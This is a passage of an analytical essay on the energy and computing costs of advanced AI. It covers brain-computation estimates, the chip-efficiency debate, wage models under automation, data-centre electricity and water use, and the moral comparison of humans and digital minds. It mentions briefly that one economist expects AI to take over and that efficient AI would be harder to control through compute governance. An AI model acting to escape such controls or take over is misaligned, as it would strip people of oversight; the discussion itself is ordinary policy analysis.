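Multiplying the estimates gives 0.4%. Only the third and fifth conditions concern the resources needed for computing. If both were certain, the product would still be only 5.4%, which means that much of the pessimism has nothing to do with energy. Multiplying also works only if each estimate fully accounts for the earlier conditions being met. The paper says that its estimates do, but researchers who had found algorithms that learn like people would probably also have found a way to run them with less computing. In that case, a probability of 16% for the cost condition seems low.

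The cost estimate assumes that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. An H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected it to cost about $2.50 an hour at scale, so matching a brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. At the higher figure, electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective by the late 2030s, which would still leave the machine 100 to 10,000 times too expensive. If 100 million such machines each drew a gigawatt, they would use the same order of magnitude of power as the Earth receives from sunlight.

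They therefore thought that cheap AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would almost certainly need far less computing than they attributed to the brain. But they didn't know how likely AGI was to need so little. They divided the possible requirements into ten ranges, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more, and gave each a 10% chance. The 16% thus depends heavily on uncertainty about software, even though the paper discusses the physics of transistors at length.

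There is now more evidence about the software. At Sharma's rate, the higher estimate of the programming agent's power use, 610 watts, corresponds to about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is in the lowest of the ten ranges. At 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 60 cents an hour. The agent can't do everything a person can, so the condition isn't met. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 50% chance that AGI would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s or more, which is over a million times as much computing as the agent uses. It seems unlikely that the abilities the agent lacks would require that much more.

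The second condition also looks somewhat easier to meet than it did. The paper points out that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can, so skills that need real practice might take an AI decades to learn. Google DeepMind's robots have since improved greatly at several household tasks within months, although they still need to improve a lot more.

For the fifth condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered AI doing a tenth of the world's paid work, or about a trillion hours a year. They estimated that this would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers of chips 100 times better than the H100, and between 30 and 3,000 one-gigawatt power stations. Training could require up to a billion more wafers. NVIDIA was using only about 20,000 wafers a year for its AI chips in early 2023, and new chip factories take three to five years to build.

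Production has grown quickly since then. The roughly 3 million AI cards that NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 would have needed about 60,000 wafers, at the paper's rate of 50 chips per wafer. That is close to 70,000 wafers a year, the lowest rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought might be enough, although the chips were nowhere near 100 times better than an H100. Money for more factories also seems to be available. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, NVIDIA's earnings in 2025 alone could pay for everything TSMC invested over three years.

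The same article quotes Sam Altman as wanting to build a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, 30 gigawatts would take about seven months, but 3,000 gigawatts would take 58 years. The programming agent's power use suggests that the lower end of this range is more realistic. A trillion hours of work a year at 24 to 610 watts would take an average of 3 to 70 gigawatts, compared with the 47 gigawatts that all the world's data centres used in 2024. This estimate assumes that the agent's power use is typical of other jobs, and it covers only computing, not the robots that physical work would also need.

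### Whether chips have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run using numbers stored in fewer bits. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argues that most talk of AGI treats computing as abstract and ignores its physical limits.

Dettmers's main concern is that moving data hasn't become more efficient nearly as fast as arithmetic has. A processor's larger caches are slower than its smallest one, even though they use the same technology, because they are further away. He says engineers could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) of arithmetic on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply it with data fast enough. He also believes that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to make up for that growth, but he thinks their performance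 for the price peaked around 2018. Since then, he argues, most gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements in how whole racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and the scaling of AI models to continue for one or two more years.

Dettmers is right that some sources of improvement are running out. In a comparison of NVIDIA servers by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, transistors per dollar didn't rise between 2020 and 2023. According to NVIDIA's site, Rubin does about 12 times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but developers can't keep shortening numbers for much longer. They are already using much of that gain. In the tests reported in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, most setups ran a new DeepSeek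 model with a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

But the claim about 2018 is too strong. In the same server comparison, operations per dollar rose about eightfold between 2017 and 2023, and operations per watt about fivefold. One-off features still count as improvements while they last, and the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated leaves room for chips to become about 200 times more efficient. More importantly, an end to better chips would make AGI impossible only if existing chips weren't good enough, and Dettmers doesn't estimate how much computing AGI would need. (He also argues that true AGI would have to do physical work, and that collecting enough data to train robots is too expensive.)

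Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. By his figures, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems that serve finished models often use less than 10%. He added that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they didn't yet show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could do.

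Perfect use of the hardware would therefore make training at most five times faster, and serving models more than ten times faster. Developers can't achieve this full speedup. Chips that serve models sit idle mostly while waiting for data, the problem that Dettmers describes, and batching recovers less of that time when conversations are long. Using the spare capacity that Fu describes would probably extend progress by a few years at most if nothing else improves.

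Dettmers's own work suggests that AI can improve a great deal without better chips. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a small model with 8 billion parameters that at first fixed almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability. It often misspelled the names of functions it was looking for. When he made the surrounding program search for the nearest match, the model solved 7% of the problems. Making sure its commands were properly closed raised this to 14%, and further changes brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that the much better-known GPT-4o scored at the time.

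Fu and Dettmers debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about hardware, but both thought AI agents were already very useful. Fu said agents could now help write GPU programs, which he considers one of the hardest kinds of programming, and Dettmers advised people to use agents to avoid being left behind.

### Limits on scale and pace

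Data centres already run agents that repair software for tens of watt-hours per fault, and AI systems have designed a complete processor. These results contradict the premise that useful reasoning requires anything like the computing in a detailed brain simulation, but they don't prove that human-level AI is feasible. In November 2026, none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, so nobody can yet measure how much power a machine with all of a person's abilities would use. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that current systems only do limited tasks, but that reply gets weaker as the systems take on more kinds of tasks, unless the remaining ones turn out to need vastly more computing.

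Their argument does hold for a machine that simulates a whole human brain at Blue Brain's level of detail. Even with 2026 chips, simulating one brain in real time would take about 0.4 terawatts, a third of American generating capacity.

Energy also limits how many human-level machines could run at once. If each one drew a kilowatt, a billion of them would need a terawatt, about 20 times the average power the world's data centres used in 2024. Companies could run millions of these machines long before they could run one for every person. More efficient chips would raise the limit, but building the power stations and chip factories would still take years.

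The limit on the pace of AI progress is probably the closest. *The case for AGI by 2030* forecasts that the main drivers of this progress will continue for at least four more years, which is longer than Dettmers expects, but they can't all continue indefinitely. If the power needed to train a leading model reached the projected 10 gigawatts by 2030 and kept doubling every year, by about 2037 a single training run would need more than the American generating capacity of 2022. Well before then, developers will have to rely more on better algorithms and more efficient chips, or accept slower progress.

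## What relative cost implies for human work

Machines could affect wages long before there was one for every person. If a machine could do someone's job for less than the cost of that person's food, housing and energy, competition could push the wage for that job below what a worker needs to live. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about whether this would happen, partly because they disagree about how scarce computing, energy and land would be.

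### From machine costs to wages

A subsistence wage is the least a person can live on. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3 a day, comes to about $0.55 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. The US government's 2025 poverty guideline for someone living alone, $15,650 a year, comes to about $7.80. A wage also has to cover the hours when the person isn't working. A person uses 1.1 kilowatts around the clock, counting the body and American-style food production, which comes to 4.8 kilowatt-hours for each hour of paid work, while a machine can work day and night.

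When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve, labour would become scarcer and pay would recover. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that machines able to do every job would remove this limit. The lowest possible wage would then depend on the energy needed to run a machine, which he thinks could be far less than a person needs. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

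His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land or anything else that investment can't increase, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Suppose the exponents on labour, capital and land (a, b and c) are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If machines multiply the labour supply by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. If capital then also grows tenfold, the wage recovers only to 79% of its original level, because the amount of land is fixed. If labour and capital both grow a millionfold, the wage falls to 25% of its original level, and technology would have to improve fourfold to restore it.

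Barnett thinks technology might well improve fast enough for many years, since the machines could also do research, but he doubts it could do so forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What comparative advantage promises

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to do. It applies even to someone who is worse at everything. Suppose a machine and a person can both write reports and answer calls:

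| | Reports per hour | Calls per hour | Reports given up per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose a business needs five calls answered every hour. If the machine answers them, it spends 15 minutes on the calls and has time to write 15 reports. The person writes one more, for a total of 16. If the person answers the calls, the machine can write 20 reports. The business gains four reports by giving the calls to the person, even though the machine answers them faster.

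The person's pay depends on what the machine costs. At $100 an hour, the machine answers a call for $5, so the business would pay a person up to $25 for five. If manufacturers build more machines until an hour costs $1, a call is worth 5 cents and the person can earn at most 25 cents an hour, less than half the World Bank's line. The person still has a comparative advantage in calls and the business still gains four reports, but those are now worth 20 cents. In general,

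wage ≤ c × h / m

where c is the machine's cost per hour, and h and m are the person's and the machine's hourly output in the task that suits the person best. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but puts no lower limit on c.

Textbook examples usually hold the number of workers fixed, so a machine that is answering calls can't also write reports. If companies can make another machine, they can get both jobs done and pay only to make and run the extra one. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the memory chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run enough leading AI agents to supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a more efficient open model, the figure rises to 8 billion. These figures don't account for the quality of the work, but no human workforce could grow that quickly.

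Tabarrok's strongest evidence is historical. He writes that workers have received 50 to 60% of output for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, which left people with money to spend on other things, and it created new tasks. For example, printing replaced copying books by hand, but demand for books grew so much that many more people became authors. Tabarrok adds that unskilled workers have already faced competition from a growing number of more capable people, and their incomes rose.

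But those competitors also had to eat, so they couldn't work for long for less than subsistence wages. Anton Korinek, in the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, argues that new technology created jobs because human labour was the bottleneck, and that no economic law guarantees it always will. He expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Low wages are already common. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Charles Dillon points out that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

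### People and horses

Horses are the usual counterexample to the idea that comparative advantage protects workers from being replaced. They presumably had a comparative advantage in something, and they can heal, reproduce and find their own food, yet engines replaced most of them. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960.

Tabarrok gives three reasons why people differ from horses. First, he thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at every job, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead at others. In the formula above, this makes h/m larger for the tasks that suit people best. That would help workers a great deal if machines stayed expensive, but a person who is half as productive as a machine costing 20 cents an hour can earn only 10 cents an hour.

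Second, unlike horses, people can use new technology, which explains much of the past rise in wages. This ability would protect wages less if machines could use the same tools, because better tools would then raise m as well as h.

The third reason is that people own the machines and will spend the proceeds on things that other people provide. A commenter on the post notes that professional chess players still have jobs, although programs play far better for much less money. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that computers could replace athletes, because spectators want to watch human effort. But such work needs customers with money. Steven Byrnes argues that if pleasing human customers were the only work left, people as a group would gradually spend their wealth on goods made by machines. They could avoid this with another source of income, such as shares or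 public payments, but then they wouldn't depend on jobs.

### Byrnes's trilemma

Byrnes thinks much of this debate goes nowhere because each side relies on a different well-tested principle. He sets out three in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025):

- When the number of workers grows, people find new productive things for them to do, so labour keeps its value.
- When demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and the price eventually falls.
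- The world economy can't keep growing by much more than 100% a year.

AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured product. The first principle implies that its price should stay high, which would also leave people well-paid work. The second implies that its price should fall close to the cost of chips and electricity, and that human wages would fall with it. If both forces are strong, entrepreneurs keep finding profitable uses for more machines and factories keep building them, so the economy grows explosively, which the third principle rules out. Byrnes concludes that nobody can consistently believe all three, and he would give up the third.

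The price at any moment depends on whether demand or supply is growing faster. Both are now growing very fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given AI result was falling 13-fold a year, and *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) measured growth in the capacity to run agents. Yet Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and leading developers' revenues have been growing about fivefold a year.

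In a footnote, Byrnes guesses that the computing and electricity for a superhuman AI, not counting a robot, would cost well under $0.10 an hour at early 2025 prices. He bases this on his low estimate of how much computing a brain does. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the upper bound of that estimate, and the earlier figure of 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, hardware included, the cost would be just under 10 cents an hour. Byrnes assumes free markets and the rule of law only for the sake of argument. He expects AI to take over, in which case wages would hardly matter.

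### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo makes the link between wages and computing explicit in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. His two main assumptions are that AGI arrives, so that some finite amount of computing can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the world's computing capacity keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so that doubling all the work doubles output.

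The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing assigned to the task and α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy can't keep growing unless it does more and more bottleneck work, so machines eventually take part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the long run, someone who competes with machines earns

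wage = P × α*

where P is the price of computing and α* is the computing needed to replace that person in the most demanding task they can do. For people in supplementary work, this is a ceiling. If they cost more, businesses would automate the work.

Restrepo cites estimates for the brain from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The table uses the two ends of that range as α* and prices each in two ways. The first price spreads the cost of hardware over five years of continuous use. Epoch AI's figure for the most cost-effective AI chip implies a hardware cost of about $4,400 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The second price uses the 97 cents per kilowatt-hour and Sharma's realistic rate of 1 trillion FLOP per joule.

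| Cost of replacing one person | Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Brain at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest chips alone, at peak rate | $0.10 an hour | $100 an hour |
| Whole data centre, at a realistic rate | $0.97 an hour | $970 an hour |
| Same, for 2,000 hours | $1,900 a year | $1.9 million a year |

The wage would be a thousand times higher if the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s than if it performs 10¹⁵. At 10¹⁵, it would be far below the American poverty guideline and, at the lower price, below the World Bank's poverty line too. At 10¹⁸, hardly any employer would replace a person until computing became much cheaper.

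But today's price of computing may be a poor guide to P. Restrepo also proves that average wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce as much as workers did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that outside, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So if the average wage had been $25 an hour and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could replace a worker, that much computing would have to cost at least $25 an hour, about 26 times as much as now. Businesses would bid up its price because it could do valuable work. With constant returns to scale, there would always be more work of equal value for new chips to do, which is a strong form of Byrnes's first principle.

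The proof holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is scarce too, the workers in the imaginary zone have to outbid the machines' owners for it, and may fail. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured", and list materials, space and energy as possible limits. In a version of the model that includes Barnett's fixed resources, wages could therefore be well below the poverty line.

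Even if wages hold up, labour's share of income shrinks. Restrepo shows that this share can't exceed the human share of all computing power, counting both brains and machines. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times the 10²¹ FLOP/s that he gives for the world's computers. Li reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. At that rate, machines would match all those brains in about 9 years, and labour could then receive at most half of output. If each brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it would take about 17 years. A shortage of power would probably slow growth before then, so neither figure is a forecast.

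### Energy, land and physical work

The same two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether machine owners could outbid farmers for land. If each machine needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, solar panels on one person's share of the world's farmland could power 30 to 60 machines, so their owners could easily outbid a farmer feeding one worker. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a single machine would need 10 to 20 hectares of panels, or 17 to 33 people's shares of farmland. Solar farms can also use deserts, where they don't compete with food crops.

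Physical work could keep wages higher than the table implies, because α* refers to the hardest task a person can do, which for many people would be physical. Suppose a $50,000 robot works 20 hours a day for five years at a third of a person's speed. Before repairs and electricity, it costs about $4 for each hour of human work it replaces, or about $20 if it wears out after a year. Office workers who lost their jobs to software could still earn close to the robot's cost if they could do the physical work.

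For now, the cost per finished task protects many jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. A low price per attempt helps little while people have to redo five projects out of six. Thompson and colleagues cite a computer vision study that found people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of a given result from newer AI models has been falling much faster than that, but price is only one of the obstacles to automating a job.

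### Who owns the machines

A wage below subsistence doesn't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also receive income from investments and other sources. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their reasoning is sound for average income, although it doesn't show that everyone would gain. If output tripled and all of it went to the owners of capital, the average income would triple, but a person who owned nothing would receive none of it without help.

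Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains to pay everyone an income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Both depend on politics. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and workers the economy no longer needed could no longer gain leverage by threatening to strike.

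## Whether resource use counts for or against building advanced AI

The power stations and chip factories that supply AI also affect people who neither lose a job to it nor own any of it. Some of them oppose building more AI because of the resources it consumes, while defenders of AI reply that people consume even more to do the same work. Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity, and the climate harm depends mostly on how companies generate that electricity. Their energy use is therefore a good reason to demand cleaner power but a weak reason for or against building advanced AI. Greater efficiency would reduce the environmental harm of each task but also make dangerous AI harder to control.

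### Electricity, emissions and water

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 analysis *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than in 2024. World electricity demand grew by only 3%, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

The agency forecasts that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Its November outlook gives roughly 1,000 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* cites agency figures for world demand of 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 33,600 in 2030. Data centres' share would therefore rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and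 they would account for about 9% of the growth in demand.

The strain is greater in some places, such as the United States. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that electricity use there will grow by more than 420 terawatt-hours over five years, partly because of data centres. Some American developers plan to build their own gas plants rather than wait for a grid connection.

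These forecasts are uncertain. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* also modelled faster adoption, greater efficiency and more severe bottlenecks. The agency now considers very rapid growth before 2030 less likely, because chips, turbines and grid connections are scarce, but it sees more room for growth afterwards.

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030. Because emissions would rise by only 70%, each kilowatt-hour would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than it does now. By 2030, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half for Chinese AI data centres, while renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2%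 of the electricity sector's total.

AI used 23.7 cubic kilometres of water in 2025, according to a report by the water-technology company Xylem. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a breakdown from the report that implies about 19 cubic kilometres for power stations, 4 for chipmaking and less than 1 for cooling, though Observer's *Sam Altman Defends A.I. Energy Use With Human Comparison, Sparking Debate* (2026) attributes the whole total to cooling. The total is about 0.6% of what the world withdraws from rivers, lakes and wells. Chipmaking accounts for most of the growth that the report forecasts by 2050. When asked about water, Altman said that ChatGPT's data centres had largely given up evaporative cooling, but that change affects only a small part of the total.

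### Why total use rises as each task takes less energy

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI query, all those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. Yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Total energy use is

E = N × e

where N is the number of tasks and e is the energy per task. If e fell tenfold and E rose by half, N must have risen 15-fold, counting tasks of equal difficulty. The major providers reported about three times as many users, so each user would have received about five times as much work. Much of the increase probably came from video, reasoning and agent tasks, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply.

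The table gives an invented example. A chatbot service cuts its energy per reply to a tenth in a year, while its users triple their requests. Agents now handle 1% of the requests, and each of these uses 1,000 times as much energy as a chat reply.

| | Requests a day | Energy per request | Energy a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, chat | 1 billion | 0.3 Wh | 300 MWh |
| Second year, chat | 2.97 billion | 0.03 Wh | 89 MWh |
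| Second year, agents | 30 million | 30 Wh | 900 MWh |

If people had kept making a billion chat requests a day, the service would have saved 270 megawatt-hours. Instead its daily use rises by 689. Economists measure the rebound effect as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels:

R = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving) = 1 − (−689 / 270) ≈ 3.6

A rebound above 1, or 100%, means total use rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that this was happening with coal as steam engines improved. In the example, the second year's total would equal the first year's if agents handled only about one request in 430.

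Not all of this growth is strictly a rebound, because people would have used agents more anyway as the agents became more capable. The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre. If engineers halved a chip's power without changing its price or speed, AI would become only about 5% cheaper, so total energy use would probably fall. Software that lets the same chip do twice as much work halves the whole cost per task, which encourages far more use.

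While AI is in short supply, a company that saves a megawatt will probably use it to serve more customers. Total consumption then depends mainly on how fast the industry can add chips and power. The IEA expects one bottleneck, a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

AI could also change energy use elsewhere. The agency estimates that known applications, such as fine-tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. To achieve this, companies would need more data and digital skills. Faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in the same year, so the two effects might roughly cancel.

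### What people still use when a machine takes over

The comparison with people can't show how much energy automation saves, because a person still eats and heats a home after a model takes over their task. Tomlinson and colleagues used an *attributional* life-cycle method, which gives each activity a share of existing impacts, rather than a *consequential* one, which estimates what a decision would change. In his critique for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, Pauliuk points out that an attributional study doesn't cover the rebound effect, which here means the added impact when cheap AI text leads people to produce much more of it.

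Someone deciding whether to automate a task needs the consequential answer:

change in energy use = M + F − T

Here M is the energy the model uses, T is the energy the person would use on the task beyond their ordinary consumption, and F is the extra energy they use on whatever they do instead. For the 500-word page in the earlier example, M is about 0.5 watt-hours by the lower estimate, and T is the 125 watt-hours that a 75-watt laptop uses in 100 minutes. Automation saves nearly all of that if the writer switches off the laptop and reads a book by daylight, but nothing if the writer uses the laptop for something else. If the writer drives 10 kilometres to see a friend, the car burns about 6,000 watt-hours of fuel, nearly 50 times what the laptop would have used.

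Automation can save more when it removes the need for a journey or a building. An employee who drives 40 kilometres to work and back uses about 25 kilowatt-hours of fuel a day, as much energy as 200 of those laptop sessions. Shortening each workday by an hour doesn't save that fuel unless the employee can commute on fewer days. Someone who loses a job may also consume less, but only because they are poorer, and the employer or its customers will probably spend the money instead.

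The same reasoning applies to the machine. A request to a half-idle server adds less energy than the average request uses, because the server was already running. If the demand lasts, the company will build more servers, and the average becomes the better estimate of the energy each request adds.

### Whether a life can count as a production cost

Altman's remark about the energy it takes "to train a human" offended many people for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic. Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, a research and campaign group, wrote that Altman was "saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent", according to the Observer. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, objected to equating technology with a human being. *Sam Altman's AI comments reveal a distinctly anti-human world view* (2026), a column in The Irish Times, called the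 idea of human obsolescence a category error because it judges people as if they were machines. It added that anyone who ranks people and AI by efficiency will see little point in spending resources on people.

Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, whose essay appears in Kritik Bakış's *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), thinks it was wrong to compare chatbots with people at all. He writes that growing up includes struggling, failing and wandering in search of wonder, and that AI companies treat these as things to cut out. He also argues that the real concern is climate change, which comes from burning fuel today and not from the energy our ancestors used. That is a fair objection to counting the energy used during human evolution. Wong's claim that a brain uses much less energy than a model for simple queries is less reliable. It holds for questions a person can answer at once, but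 in 43 seconds a brain uses as much energy as Google's median prompt.

The main reply is that Altman was correcting an unequal comparison between training a model and a human answering one question. He also conceded that AI's total energy use was a fair concern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that his interviewer had cited claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several phone charges. Those claims are far too high for ordinary queries, since a phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, enough for about 60 of Google's median prompts. Governments estimate the cost of raising a child without implying that the child is worth that amount. Even the columnist in The Irish Times found the argument fairly banal in one sense.

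Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined*, accepts that the correction can be coherent, but distinguishes using it to measure the resources people and machines consume from using it to treat them as comparable in value because they consume comparable resources. Johar argues that the second use makes it seem rational to discard people when a cheaper service is good enough. Johar wants rights and dignity to come first, with efficiency guiding choices only within those limits. A commenter replies that Johar asserts this order without defending it, and asks which rights count and whose.

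The reply succeeds as a defence of Altman's remark itself, because his words don't imply that people matter only for what they produce. But the critics are right that the comparison would be a terrible basis for deciding who gets food or housing. A child's food supports a childhood that is valuable in itself, as well as helping to produce a future employee. Dividing the food's energy by the adult's later output treats that childhood as only a means to the output. A data centre's electricity, by contrast, is useful only for what the machines do for others, unless the machines have interests of their own.

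### Digital minds and welfare per joule

Some people take that possibility seriously. Wong mentions, disapprovingly, that Anthropic is studying whether its model Claude can feel distress and lets it end abusive conversations. If machines could be well or badly off, one could ask whether people or machines produce more welfare from the same resources.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds might gain far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. They call such a mind a *super-beneficiary*. Anyone with enough hardware could copy one quickly, so a small amount of resources might support many of them. A computer could also run a mind faster than a brain does, giving it more experience each year. Its designers could give it tastes that take few resources to satisfy, or pleasures that don't fade with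 repetition. Shulman and Bostrom also consider *super-patients*, whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more than a person's.

The argument assumes that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, although some theories of moral status don't require consciousness. It also assumes that welfare can be compared across very different minds. How much energy such minds would need depends partly on engineering. Using Carlsmith's central estimate and Sharma's efficiency figure, a machine with a brain's computing power would draw 1 kilowatt, while the average person accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of primary energy. If both had equal welfare, the machine would produce 2.5 times as much welfare per joule, though power-station losses would offset most of that advantage. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the machine would draw 100 kilowatts and the person would be 40 times more efficient.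 If chips became 200 times more efficient, the machine's power draw on the central estimate would fall to 5 watts, giving it a 500-fold advantage. Running the mind faster wouldn't change these ratios much, because ten times the speed takes about ten times the power.

None of this matters if digital computers can't be conscious, and no existing test settles whether they can. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory links consciousness to a system's physical structure, not its program. It implies that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while simulating a brain perfectly, although a neuromorphic machine might have much more. Defenders of digital consciousness often imagine replacing someone's neurons one by one with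 artificial parts that do the same job. The person would behave as before, and it is hard to say at what point their consciousness would disappear.

Even if machines were conscious, their minds would be hard to count. If a server handling a batch of a hundred conversations is one mind, it uses a hundred times as much energy per mind as it would if each conversation were a separate mind. Engineers can measure the server's electricity use, but they can't tell which count is right.

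Other objections are ethical. Someone who thinks morality requires us to make existing people happy, but not to create more happy people, sees no duty to create digital minds. A defender of rights would say that nobody may take a person's food to run a happier machine. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to maximising total welfare by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from everything it consumes that we would have to sacrifice everyone else to it.

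Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend such a sacrifice. They consider giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people, which would be almost as good for total welfare as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. People could still live well on 0.01% if the economy grew enough, but it would have to be 10,000 times larger than today's just to preserve their present average income. The same efficiency is also a reason for caution, because creating digital minds that suffer would take few resources.

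### Efficient AI is harder to regulate

The largest AI systems are currently hard to hide. The IEA tracks AI data centres by satellite and found that the capacity of the most advanced ones more than tripled in 18 months. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large fridge could have the same peak power demand as 65 households. Its load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Power companies can detect demand like this, and satellites can photograph the data centre and its gas turbines.

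In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that computing is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because officials can count chips and restrict their sale, and few companies make the best ones. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it imposes extra duties on the developer.

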